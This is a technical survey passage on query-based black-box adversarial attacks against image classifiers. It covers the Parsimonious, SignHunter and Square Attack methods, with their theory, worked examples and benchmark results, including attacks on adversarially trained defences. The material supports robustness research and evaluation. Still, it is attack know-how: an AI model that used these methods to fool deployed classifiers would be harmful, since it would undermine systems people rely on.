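The white-box version of the attack is more informative about the interior of the region. On ImageNet with ε at 0.05, it and PGD both succeeded on every image, but its perturbations averaged 0.019 in l-infinity norm, against 0.049 for PGD. A typical image in this test therefore had adversarial examples at well under half the permitted size. Chen, Zhou and colleagues do not report these sizes for the black-box version. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) returns to Frank-Wolfe methods for attackers with full access.

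### What an interior search can reach, and what small probes cost

An interior search can succeed on an image that has no adversarial corners, such as the disc example in the previous section. With steps of 0.2 and enough probes to get clear gradient signs right, NES would reach an adversarial point in that example on its second step, whereas a corner search would fail however many queries it made.

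An interior search can also stop as soon as the prediction changes, so it may find a perturbation smaller than the limit, whereas a corner search has to start again with a smaller ε to find one.

A drawback of these methods is that they depend on very small differences in score. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry note that smaller probes estimate the slope more accurately but are less reliable because of noise and limited numerical precision. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES's performance varied between networks, probably because its estimates become unstable when a network's output is not smooth.

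Ordinary image files store each pixel value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, but the NES probes for Inception v3 changed a typical value by only 0.001. If the current image is already stored in such a file, rounding would erase about 95 per cent of the changes in each probe. An attacker who has to upload ordinary files would need larger probes, which estimate the slope less accurately wherever the loss is curved. Rounding hardly affects a corner attack with ε at 0.05, because the attack changes each unclipped pixel value by about 13 steps.

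## Local search over blocks of signs: the Parsimonious attack

NES and Bandits use most of their queries to estimate gradients. The attack by Moon and colleagues, usually called Parsimonious, estimates no gradients and queries only full-size perturbations. It moves from corner to corner of the l-infinity ball by reversing the signs of square blocks of pixels. In this report's terms, it is both a vertex-restricted and a sign-flipping search.

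### Choosing a set instead of a perturbation

To pick a corner, the attacker only has to decide which pixel values go up, since all the others go down. Moon and colleagues therefore describe a corner by a set S, which contains the pixel values that get +ε. If V is the set of all pixel values, those in V but outside S get −ε. The attacker wants the set with the largest value of

F(S) = f( x + ε · Σ_{i in S} eᵢ − ε · Σ_{i not in S} eᵢ ),

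with eᵢ defined as for ZOO. In an untargeted attack, f is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In a targeted attack, f is the logarithm of the target class's probability. Each value of F costs one query.

The marginal gain of a pixel value i is the change in F when it joins the set, which moves it from −ε to +ε:

Δ(i | S) = F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S).

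F is submodular if the gain from adding an element never rises as the set grows. That is, Δ(i | A) ≥ Δ(i | B) whenever A is a subset of B and i is not in B. Greedy methods, which always take the step with the largest immediate gain, have performance guarantees for many problems with submodular objectives.

A classifier's loss does not generally have this property, and Moon and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixel values, a and b. The original image is (0, 0), ε is 1 and the loss is log(1 + exp(a + b)). The loss is 0.13 when both values are −1, 0.69 when one is −1 and the other is +1, and 2.13 when both are +1. Raising b from −1 to +1 therefore increases the loss by 0.57 if a is −1, but by 1.43 if a is +1.

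The classifier in this example is linear, so the gain rises only because the loss is curved. An attacker who measured the score a + b would gain 2 from raising each pixel value, in either order. With the loss log(1 + exp(a − b)), the gain from raising b instead falls from −0.57 to −1.43 once a has been raised. For a linear two-class model with this loss, gains rise for every pair of pixel values whose weights have the same sign. The rising gains do no harm in this example, because a greedy attacker raises both values and reaches the best corner.

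### What the approximation bound still promises

The full local search alternates between adding pixel values to S and removing them, as long as each change raises F. It stops at a local optimum, where no single addition or removal raises F. Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák proved in 2011 that if F is submodular and never negative, either this set or its complement (the corner with every sign reversed) has at least a third of the maximum value of F.

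Moon and colleagues extend the result to functions that are only approximately submodular. If C is the best set, then

max{ F(S), F(V∖S) } ≥ ⅓ · ( F(C) + ξλ ),

provided that the sum in brackets is not negative. Here λ is the submodularity index, which compares the gain from adding two pixel values together with the sum of their separate gains, and takes the worst case over all pairs and starting sets. It is zero for a submodular function and negative otherwise. In the counterexample it is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2.00, or about −0.87. The factor ξ depends on how the sets S and C overlap, and grows roughly with the square of the number of signs.

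This growth makes the bound very weak in practice. If there are 192 signs, and S and C contain 96 each and share 48, then ξ is 9,168. Even if the best corner has a loss of 10, which means a probability of about 0.00005 for the true class, the bound gives no guarantee once λ is below −0.0011. A single pair of signs that reinforce each other slightly is enough to push λ below that value. Moon and colleagues do not estimate λ for a neural network.

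The bound also covers only the loss, so it does not guarantee a misclassification. If the best corner has a loss of 1.5, a third of that is 0.5, at which the classifier still gives the true class a probability of 61 per cent. For targeted attacks F is negative, so the attacker must first add a constant to it, and a guarantee of a third of the enlarged total is weaker. The experiments also run only one round of additions and removals at each block size, so the search may not reach a local optimum. The case for the method therefore depends on its performance, including in the earlier test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, where local search reached a slightly higher loss than PGD.

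### Greedy insertion and deletion with a heap

The search starts with S empty, so every pixel value is initially lowered by ε. In the insertion phase, the attacker measures the gain of each candidate outside S, adds the one with the largest gain, and repeats until no gain is positive. The deletion phase removes members of S the same way, as long as this raises the loss.

If the attacker measured every remaining gain again after each insertion, inserting 96 of 192 candidates would take about 13,900 queries, more than the standard budget of 10,000. Moon and colleagues therefore use lazy evaluation, a shortcut that Minoux published in 1978. The attacker stores the gains in a heap, a data structure that keeps the largest number on top, and measures only the top candidate again. If its new gain is still at least as large as the next stored one, the attacker inserts the candidate. Otherwise, the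 attacker returns it to the heap with its new gain and measures the next candidate on top.

Suppose four candidates have gains of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05. The attacker inserts the first and measures the second again. Its gain has fallen to 0.12, which is still above the third's 0.10, so the attacker inserts it without measuring the other two again. The attacker then measures the third again and finds a gain of −0.02. This is the largest gain left, but it is not positive, so insertion ends. This takes six queries, while measuring every remaining gain after each insertion would take nine.

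The shortcut gives the same result as the full greedy search if F is submodular, because an old gain can then only be too high. Otherwise, an old gain may also be too low. In the example, the fourth candidate's gain might have risen to 0.15, but the attacker stopped without measuring it again.

### From coarse blocks to fine ones

An ImageNet picture has far too many pixel values to measure each one even once, so Moon and colleagues use square blocks of pixels as the elements of the set. Neighbouring pixels tend to matter in similar ways, which Bandits also exploits with its tiles. The attack builds the perturbation at 256 by 256 pixels and stretches it to the 299 by 299 pixels that Inception v3 takes. The first blocks are 32 pixels wide, which gives 8 by 8 blocks in each of three colours, or 192 signs.

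After one round of insertion and deletion, the search splits each block into four. Each new block keeps the old block's sign, so the split doesn't change the image and requires no queries. The second level has 768 signs, the third 3,072 and the fourth 12,288. On CIFAR-10, the first blocks are 4 pixels wide, which again gives 192 signs, and the third level has one sign for each of the 3,072 pixel values.

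Each level needs at least one query per sign. The first three levels therefore take at least 4,032 queries, and the fourth cannot finish within a budget of 10,000. Greedy search does not require blocks, and *GreedyPixel*, a 2025 attack, works on single pixels.

Moon and colleagues also divide the blocks into mini-batches of 64, which makes three batches on the first level and twelve on the second. The attacker runs insertion and deletion on one batch before moving to the next, so the first insertion comes after 64 queries. Without batches, the attacker would have to measure all 192 gains before the first insertion, and all 768 on the next level. But the attacker now takes the best block in the batch, which may not be the best in the image.

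### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Moon and colleagues tested Parsimonious alongside NES and Bandits, with the networks and query budgets given in the previous section. They used 10,000 images for the untargeted ImageNet test at ε = 0.05, and 1,000 each for the targeted test and CIFAR-10.

The two columns headed "where NES succeeded" compare Parsimonious with Bandits on the images that NES also fooled.

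| Test | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average where NES succeeded: Parsimonious | Average where NES succeeded: Bandits | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 | 603 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.03 | 95.9% | 1,129 | 420 | 537 | 774 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, ε = 0.01 | 81.3% | 2,141 | 1,249 | 852 | 1,052 | 99.5% |
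| ImageNet, targeted, ε = 0.05 | 99.9% | 7,485 | 5,373 | 7,371 | 26,421 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale | 48.0% | 1,261 | 356 | 247 | 520 | 47.2% |

Parsimonious beats both interior searches, NES and Bandits, in every test. In the targeted test, where NES was the stronger of the two, Parsimonious needs 7,485 queries on average, compared with 16,284 for NES. Weak tuning of NES and Bandits is unlikely to explain the results at the smaller limits, because Moon and colleagues retuned both attacks for each of those limits.

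When the perturbation limit ε falls from 0.05 to 0.01, Parsimonious's lead over Bandits in success rate grows from 3.6 to 8.9 percentage points (81.3 against 72.4 per cent at ε = 0.01). But on the images that NES also fooled, its saving in queries shrinks from 38 to 19 per cent, possibly because coarse patterns suffice less often when each pixel value can change by only 0.01.

The medians fit this explanation. At ε = 0.05, half of the successful attacks ended within 237 queries. The first level takes 192 queries for the initial insertion gains and more for the deletion phase, so many of these attacks probably succeeded with blocks 32 pixels wide. At ε = 0.01, the median was 1,249 queries, which is more than the minimum of 960 for the first two levels.

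These tests don't show how much of the reduction in queries comes from searching only the corners, because the attacks also differ in the size of the search. Parsimonious began with 192 signs, while Bandits searched about 7,500 values in the same test.

### How strong is a 20-step PGD attack?

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Parsimonious had a slightly higher success rate than white-box PGD, 48.0 against 47.2 per cent. But the difference is eight images out of 1,000, and PGD was run only once, for 20 steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

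Results from a closely related network show how much restarts can strengthen PGD. The attack code, *parsimonious blackbox attack* (Moon, An and Song, 2019), uses the public version of a network from Mądry's group. The group also trained a second version with the same design and initially kept its weights secret for a competition, *cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). On the second version, accuracy was 47.04 per cent after 20 steps of PGD from one starting point and 45.21 per cent with ten restarts.

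Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, appear to have tested the same second network, since they list the same reported accuracy of 47.04 per cent. They measured an accuracy of 87.14 per cent on unaltered images, which gives PGD a success rate of 46.0 per cent for the single run and 48.1 per cent with restarts. Auto-PGD, their version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, reduced accuracy to 44.75 per cent in 100 steps, a success rate of 48.6 per cent. AutoAttack, which combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, reduced accuracy to 44.04 per cent, a success rate of 49.5 per cent.

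If ten restarts helped as much on the public network, PGD would reach about 49 per cent and overtake Parsimonious. The two networks aren't identical, so this is only an estimate, but Parsimonious's lead of 0.8 points is small compared with the gains from better white-box attacks. Croce and Hein also found that the loss under PGD with a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, so 20 steps from one starting point can get stuck at a mediocre loss.

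Parsimonious thus comes close to strong white-box attacks on this network, which is notable for a black-box attack. On ImageNet, the same kind of 20-step PGD attack outperforms it at every limit, by 18 percentage points at ε = 0.01.

### The fixed grid and early choices

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the blocks lie on a fixed grid, whereas their Square Attack can place a square anywhere. Suppose the classifier is sensitive to a 32 by 32 pixel square that is offset from a block by 16 pixels to the right and 16 pixels down. The square covers a quarter of each of four blocks, so no choice of first-level signs matches it. Four second-level blocks match it exactly, but the attacker has to reach that level and find the right signs among 768. If the offset is 8 pixels, the attacker needs the third level, which has 3,072 signs. Another way to avoid the fixed grid is to use blocks that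 follow the content of the image.

Greedy choices can also miss a pair of blocks that raises the loss only when both are switched. Suppose that switching either block alone to plus lowers the loss by 0.1, but switching both raises it by 1.0. Both individual gains are negative, so the attacker switches neither block and never tries the pair. This can't happen with a submodular function, because switching the first block can't increase the gain from switching the second.

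The order of the choices also matters. The attacker measures the first batch while every other block is still at −ε, so a sign that looked good then may be a poor choice once later batches have changed. With only one round per level, the attacker can't revisit that sign until the blocks have split. Reversing the old block then takes four separate flips, one for each smaller block. Each flip has to raise the loss on its own, even if the loss would rise only after all four.

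## Sign flips by repeated halving: SignHunter

SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, starts with the whole image as a single block. It flips the block's sign, keeps or undoes the flip after one query, and then does the same with halves, quarters and ever smaller parts. Parsimonious, by contrast, starts with 192 blocks and tests 64 of them before it changes the first sign. The rationale also differs, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly present SignHunter as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient without estimating its sizes.

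### The search for gradient signs

Take a sign vector s, a probe length δ and the gradient g of the loss J. If the loss is nearly linear over the length of the probe, then

[ J(x + δs) − J(x) ] / δ ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_dg_d.

We call the right-hand side the slope along s. It is largest when s matches the signs of the gradient, and each sign in s contributes to it separately, which Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly call separability. The attacker can therefore flip any group of signs and check whether the slope rises to learn whether the flip improved that group, whatever the other signs are.

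SignHunter starts from a sign vector, such as all plus. It flips all the signs, then the first half of the vector, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs. It keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far, and otherwise undoes it. The attack sets δ equal to ε, so every probe in this first pass is a corner of the l-infinity ball and may be an adversarial example. The attacker stops as soon as the predicted class changes.

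Suppose an image has four pixel values and the loss is exactly linear, with gradient (4, −1, −3, −2). The correct signs are (+, −, −, −), which give a slope of 10.

| Evaluation | What changes | Signs tried | Slope | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | + + + + | −2 | |
| 2 | All | − − − − | 2 | Keep |
| 3 | First half | + + − − | 8 | Keep |
| 4 | Second half | + + + + | −2 | Undo |
| 5 | First sign | − + − − | 0 | Undo |
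| 6 | Second sign | + − − − | 10 | Keep |
| 7 | Third sign | + − + − | 4 | Undo |
| 8 | Fourth sign | + − − + | 6 | Undo |

Eight evaluations recover every sign, but the first three already reach 8 of the possible 10, with only the sign of the smallest gradient entry still wrong. The fourth evaluation repeats the first, so an attacker who kept a record could skip it.

### What the halving gains

An attacker could recover all the signs with fewer queries by flipping them one at a time, which takes d + 1. Halving takes about twice as many because it has to finish with the same single flips. Its advantage is in the earlier rounds, when the attacker flips large blocks. Whether the attacker keeps a block's flip depends on the combined effect of all its signs, with larger gradient entries counting more. One query can therefore improve thousands of signs on balance, even though many of them get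 worse.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give an extreme case in which all gradient entries have the same size and the starting vector is right in its first half and wrong in its second. SignHunter then needs three queries, however long the vector is. In a less favourable case, where the entries have equal size but random signs, finishing the level with B blocks gives an expected slope of about √(2B/πd) times the maximum. For an ImageNet picture, 512 queries complete the level with 256 blocks and reach about 2.5 per cent of the maximum. Flipping 512 signs one at a time would reach about 0.2 per cent.

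Real gradients are probably easier for SignHunter than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar entries. If the attacker lists the pixel values row by row, the early blocks are horizontal bands, and with an all-plus start each band becomes uniformly brighter or darker. In this form, SignHunter benefits from the same similarity that Bandits exploits with tiles, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly write that SignHunter uses no prior knowledge of images. A random start would lose most of this benefit, since flipping a band of random signs gives another band of random signs. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (2026) criticises most black-box attacks for neglecting the starting point, and lists random noise and all-plus perturbations among the usual choices.

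Researchers disagree about how to classify SignHunter. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, groups it with gradient-estimation methods such as Bandits. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as a local search over corners on a grid that becomes finer, much like Parsimonious. The second description fits the attack's behaviour better, because gradient estimation normally uses tiny probes around the current image, while SignHunter compares the loss at full-size perturbations and does not need the slope at the original image. The main difference from Parsimonious is that SignHunter accepts the first flip that helps, while Parsimonious looks for the best flip in a batch.

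### The guarantee relative to FGSM

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter is at least as effective as FGSM after 2 to the power ⌈log₂ d + 1⌉ queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. By then the search has flipped each sign individually and kept the better setting, so it has the complete gradient sign vector, which is all that FGSM uses. The formula gives 2,048 queries for MNIST, 8,192 for CIFAR-10 and 1,048,576 for ImageNet. These counts exceed the paper's shorthand of 2d because d is not a power of two and the formula counts some empty blocks at the end of the list. The standard limit of 10,000 queries is too low for the guarantee to apply on ImageNet.

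The theorem also requires that differences in loss between probes reflect the slope accurately, or at least rank the sign vectors in the same order as the slope does. This is a mild requirement for tiny probes, but SignHunter's probes have length ε, so the loss has to be close to linear across the whole ball. The theorem is therefore most likely to apply where FGSM works well.

SignHunter may still do better than FGSM where the loss is curved, because it uses the loss at the corners it visits and makes many attempts instead of one. In a CIFAR-10 test that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, FGSM failed on 32 per cent of the images and SignHunter on 21 per cent, although SignHunter is generally weaker under that limit. Its successful attacks took 692 queries on average, far fewer than a full pass.

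### How many queries all the signs would take

A puzzle in information theory partly motivated SignHunter. An oracle holds a hidden sign vector. For each vector the player submits, the oracle returns the Hamming distance, the number of positions where the two vectors differ. Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, studied how few queries are enough to identify the hidden vector.

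A simple count gives a lower bound. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to d, so m queries can produce at most (d + 1) to the power m different sequences of answers. There are 2 to the power d possible vectors, and each needs its own sequence. Therefore

m ≥ d / log₂(d + 1).

This is about 14,900 queries for the 268,203 values of an ImageNet picture, 266 for CIFAR-10, and 82 for MNIST. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also show that d queries are always enough, because each distance gives one linear equation for the hidden signs.

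They take the lower bound as a reason to estimate signs instead of the full gradient, which takes on the order of d queries to estimate. But a lower bound rules out faster methods without showing that any method comes close to it. SignHunter uses about 2d queries to recover every sign, while measuring the full gradient of a linear loss one pixel value at a time takes d + 1. SignHunter saves queries by stopping long before it has all the signs.

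An attacker can stop early because a sign vector with many errors is often good enough, as the earlier experiment with partly random gradient signs showed. The lower bound is for a player who must find one particular vector, so an attack that succeeds after a few hundred queries doesn't contradict it.

The bound does not apply directly to loss queries, because a loss query does not return a Hamming distance, and a higher loss need not mean fewer wrong signs. In the example with gradient (4, −1, −3, −2), the four sign vectors with one wrong sign have slopes of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The vector (+, +, −, +) has two wrong signs, but its slope of 4 is higher than the lowest of these.

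A real number can also carry more information than a distance. If the attacker knew that the gradient entries had sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8, and measured a slope of 5 along the all-plus vector, that one query would reveal all four signs, because only −1 + 2 − 4 + 8 gives 5. The counting argument behind the lower bound doesn't apply here, because the answer can take more than d + 1 values. Real attackers don't know the sizes and can't measure the loss with unlimited precision, so they learn much less from each query.

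Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to turn loss queries into approximate Hamming distances by measuring the average size of a sample of gradient entries. In a test with 80 signs, an existing search method found the hidden vector in 22 queries when all gradient entries had the same size. When the entries had two different sizes, it used 51 queries and got four signs wrong. They also tried a global search over all corners, which had a theoretical guarantee but was slow in practice. SignHunter did better than both on small test problems, so they used it for the experiments on images.

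### Results on networks without adversarial training

The main l-infinity tests used ordinary networks, 1,000 images from each collection and a budget of 10,000 queries. The averages cover successful attacks only.

| Test | SignHunter: failure rate, average queries | ZO-SignSGD | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0%, 11 | 63%, 157 | 63%, 235 | 68%, 328 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 12 on the 0-to-255 scale | 7%, 121 | 37%, 161 | 37%, 313 | 95%, 432 |
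| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 2%, 579 | 23%, 1,055 | 26%, 1,536 | 7%, 1,010 |

On MNIST, SignHunter fooled the network on every image with an average of about 12 queries, according to the text of Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's paper. The search finishes flipping quarters of the list after eight queries, so a typical attack ended while it was flipping eighths. The ImageNet average of 579 queries falls in the level where the list is split into 512 blocks of about 524 pixel values each. All three averages are below the minimum number of queries needed to recover every sign from a Hamming oracle.

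The rival attacks may not have been well tuned. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the published settings performed poorly in their software, so they retuned the rivals on an artificial loss that is highest when the image is uniformly mid-grey. This loss suits SignHunter, because most pixels need to move in the same direction and the best allowed point lies on the boundary, but it is a poor guide to a real network. Bandits failed on 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, far more than NES, although it usually beats NES in untargeted tests. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly invited others to supply better-tuned versions.

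The ImageNet comparison is more reliable, because Bandits performed about as well there as in Moon and colleagues' test. SignHunter used 43 per cent fewer queries on average than Bandits and had a failure rate of 2 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Bandits. Parsimonious was not included, but in its own ImageNet test with the same limit and budget, it had a similar success rate to SignHunter and needed somewhat more queries. The two tests used different images, so we can't tell from them which attack is better, but the difference between the two corner attacks seems small compared with their lead over NES.

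Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that across all their tests, including those with a Euclidean limit, SignHunter is 3.8 times less failure-prone than the earlier attacks combined. This figure matches the sum of the best rival's failure rate in each of the six tests, divided by SignHunter's total. The two MNIST tests account for more than half of the rivals' total, so the figure depends heavily on the dataset where the rivals' tuning is most doubtful.

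### Results on defended networks

Besides the CIFAR-10 challenge described earlier, Mądry's group ran one for an adversarially trained MNIST network. The group had released the weights by the time of SignHunter, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly treated the networks as black boxes and allowed 5,000 queries per image. They attacked all 10,000 test images in each dataset.

| Challenge | Accuracy under SignHunter | Best earlier black-box entry | PGD with restarts | Average queries per success |
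|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.47% | 92.76% | 89.71% | 233 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale | 47.16% | 63.39% | 45.71% | 569 |

SignHunter took first place in both black-box rankings, but the earlier entries did not query the target. They used images prepared on other networks and relied on those images fooling the target too. The CIFAR-10 result shows how much an attacker gains from access to the scores, but doesn't show that SignHunter is better than other attacks with the same access. On MNIST, SignHunter used 5,000 queries per image and lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points more than the best entry that made no queries.

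The white-box results are a better comparison. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter almost matched a single 20-step run of PGD on the same network, while PGD with ten restarts was about 1.5 points stronger (2 points by the challenge's figure).

The third defended network was an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples made for several other networks. This defence, called ensemble adversarial training, is meant to resist attackers who use substitute models, and it gave the network little protection against SignHunter. With ε at 0.0625, SignHunter raised the network's error from 26.73 per cent to 40.61 per cent after 20 queries and 90.75 per cent after 1,000. Among images that the network originally classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 19 per cent after 20 queries and 87 per cent after 1,000. The strongest substitute-model attack in earlier tests of the defence had raised the error only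 to 33.4 per cent.

### Leaving the corners after a full pass

If SignHunter completes a pass without success, it starts again from the corner it has found. The step is still ε, and the attack still clips each pixel value to the ball around the original image. A pixel value already at +ε stays there if its next sign is plus. If the sign is minus, the pixel value returns to its original level, because reaching −ε would take a step of 2ε.

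In the four-value example, the first pass ends at the corner with signs (+, −, −, −) and a slope of 10. If the second pass starts with all signs plus, the first value stays at +ε and the other three return to zero, which reduces the rise in loss from 10ε to 4ε. A full pass then brings it back to 10ε at the same corner. The second pass can't reach any other corner unless some pixel values are close to black or white.

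Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw such dips in the public MNIST challenge, where the loss fell after about every 2d queries. They conjecture that the loss fell because the new probes were no longer at corners. They ask whether SignHunter would work better if it stayed at corners, and suggest doubling the step to 2ε.

The restart itself may explain the dips just as well. For the black background of an MNIST image, the allowed interval runs only from 0 to ε. If the attack also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of ε moves a background pixel from one end of this interval to the other, never to a value in between. But the new starting vector still overwrites the background signs set in the first pass, so the loss would fall even if every pixel stayed at an end of its allowed interval.

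Doubling the step would not solve this problem. A step of 2ε from any corner, followed by clipping, leads to x + εs. The second pass would therefore make no use of the first, and with the same starting vector it would repeat the first pass query by query. To stay at corners and keep its progress, the attack would have to continue flipping the signs it has already found.

The abstract of the conference version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2020), repeats the main query counts but does not answer the question about corners. *Fast and efficient black-box testing for AI cybersecurity*, from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, does not answer it either, and presents the attack as a way to test models before deployment.

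Square Attack changes selected pixel values by 2ε in either direction, so it stays at corners and keeps its earlier progress. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter on several ImageNet networks. SignHunter's departure from the corners cannot explain that saving, because SignHunter never completes a pass on ImageNet within 10,000 queries. MNIST would be better for testing the effect of leaving the corners, since a budget of 5,000 queries allows more than two passes. An experimenter could compare the published restart with a fresh search at the corners and with a search that continues from the recovered signs.

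## Random squares at the corners: Square Attack

Parsimonious and SignHunter work through a list of blocks in a set order. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, instead draws a new square at a random position for every query and keeps it if the margin falls. It doesn't store gains or estimate slopes. Rastrigin described this kind of random search in 1963. Its efficiency depends mostly on what the attacker draws at random.

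### Stripes first, then squares

The first query covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, the attacker draws a random sign and changes the whole column by +ε or −ε. Every later query changes one square of the best image so far:

1. Take the side length h from a fixed schedule.
2. Draw a position at random among those where the square fits inside the image.
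3. Draw one sign for each colour channel, and add 2ε times that sign to all the channel's values in the square.
4. Clip the result to the l-infinity ball and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Query the classifier, and keep the new image only if its margin is lower.

The attack stops as soon as the classifier is wrong. When the drawn sign is plus, the step of 2ε moves a perturbation of −ε to +ε, and clipping returns a perturbation that was already +ε to +ε. Each square therefore replaces the old signs inside it with new ones, so every query is at a corner of the l-infinity ball.

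About half of the values under the first square already have the drawn sign, so a square of side 50 changes roughly 3,750 of its 7,500 values. A square that lands on a patch already uniform in each channel has a one in eight chance of changing nothing and wasting the query. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, although undoing a large square takes many small ones.

The only free parameter is p, the share of the image that the first square covers. The side h is the whole number closest to √(p·w²), where w is the width of the image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves p eight times. For a 224-pixel image and p = 0.05, the first side is √2,508.8, or about 50, and the rest follow:

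| Iterations completed | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the square | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The attack never gets close to testing each pixel separately. Even its last 2,000 squares contain only 18,000 pixels in total, counting overlaps, while the image has 50,176.

The attacker stretches or compresses the schedule for other budgets, so they have to choose the budget in advance. The version in torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, halves p one extra time, after 500 iterations, which would bring the final side down to 2. Its defaults are p = 0.8 and 5,000 queries.

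For targeted attacks, Square Attack minimises the cross-entropy loss for the target class instead of the margin loss, starting from p = 0.01. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the margin loss inefficient in this setting, possibly because the strongest rival class keeps changing and successive squares work against each other. On Inception v3, the targeted attack succeeded on all 1,000 images, with 4,584 queries on average.

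### Why squares suit convolutional networks

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over the image. At each position, an s by s filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. If an attacker changes some of those pixels by at most ε each, the sum can shift by at most ε times the total absolute weight on the changed pixels. This limit is highest where the whole filter lies inside the changed area.

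An attacker with a fixed number of pixels to change should therefore choose the shape that contains the most complete filter positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this is a square, or as close to one as the number of pixels allows. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square contains 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle 10, and a 2 by 18 rectangle none.

This argument concerns the largest possible shift, which the attacker reaches only if the signs of the perturbation match those of the filter's weights. Square Attack gives every value in one channel of a square the same sign. A filter whose weights sum to zero in each channel, as in many edge detectors, responds to such a perturbation only at the square's border. The argument therefore supports changing neighbouring pixels together more than it supports giving them the same sign.

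Square Attack uses equal signs within a square because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, the same regularity that Bandits exploits with tiles. If the gradient is constant across a square of side h, the combined effect of equal signs grows in proportion to h², whereas independent signs mostly cancel and their combined effect grows only in proportion to h. Under the linear approximation, equal signs are therefore about 50 times as effective at side 50.

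Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels between the ones they read. The attack succeeded on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries, so it doesn't seem to depend on ordinary filters.

### What the convergence result covers

The theorem concerns a random search that minimises a loss g over T steps by drawing a random update δ each time and keeping it if the loss falls. The updates must average zero and meet two conditions for a step size γₜ:

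E‖δₜ‖² ≤ C·γₜ² and E|⟨δₜ, v⟩| ≥ C̃·γₜ·‖v‖ for every direction v.

Here E is the average over random draws, ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and C and C̃ are positive constants. The first condition limits the size of the updates. Under the second, no direction can be invisible to the search. If γₜ = γ/√T and the gradient of g changes at a rate of at most L, then

min over t of E‖∇g(xₜ)‖ ≤ ( 2 / γC̃√T ) · ( g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2 ).

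With enough steps, the search therefore reaches points where the loss is almost flat.

Square Attack does not meet several of this theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, but the ResNet-50 in the tests uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. It also assumes that updates are not projected, but in Square Attack clipping cancels a large part of most updates. Finally, it requires steps that shrink as T grows, but even the smallest possible square changes a pixel value by 2ε.

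The sampling distribution is different too. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the second condition for a variant that draws a separate sign for each value in the square and lets squares wrap around the edge of the image. The condition can fail when every pixel in the square changes by the same amount. For example, if the gradient entries have equal size and alternate in sign like a chequerboard, any square with an even side contains as many plus as minus entries, so the change has no first-order effect. Even for the variant, a point where the loss is flat need not be an adversarial example.

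### What each design choice saves

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested ten versions of the attack, all of which search the corners, on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used an ordinary ResNet-50, ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0 per cent, so their average query counts can be compared directly.

| Changed pixels | Random signs | Starting perturbation | Average queries | Median queries |
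|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per value | Random signs | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered at random | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
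| Square | One per channel | Random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The full attack needs 5.5 times fewer queries than the version with scattered pixels and independent signs. Sharing a sign within each channel saves only 15 per cent of the queries when the pixels are scattered, but 52 per cent when they form a square. This fits the argument about similar gradient entries, because the best sign is less likely to be the same for scattered pixels. Using one sign for all three channels raises the average from 73 to 129 queries.

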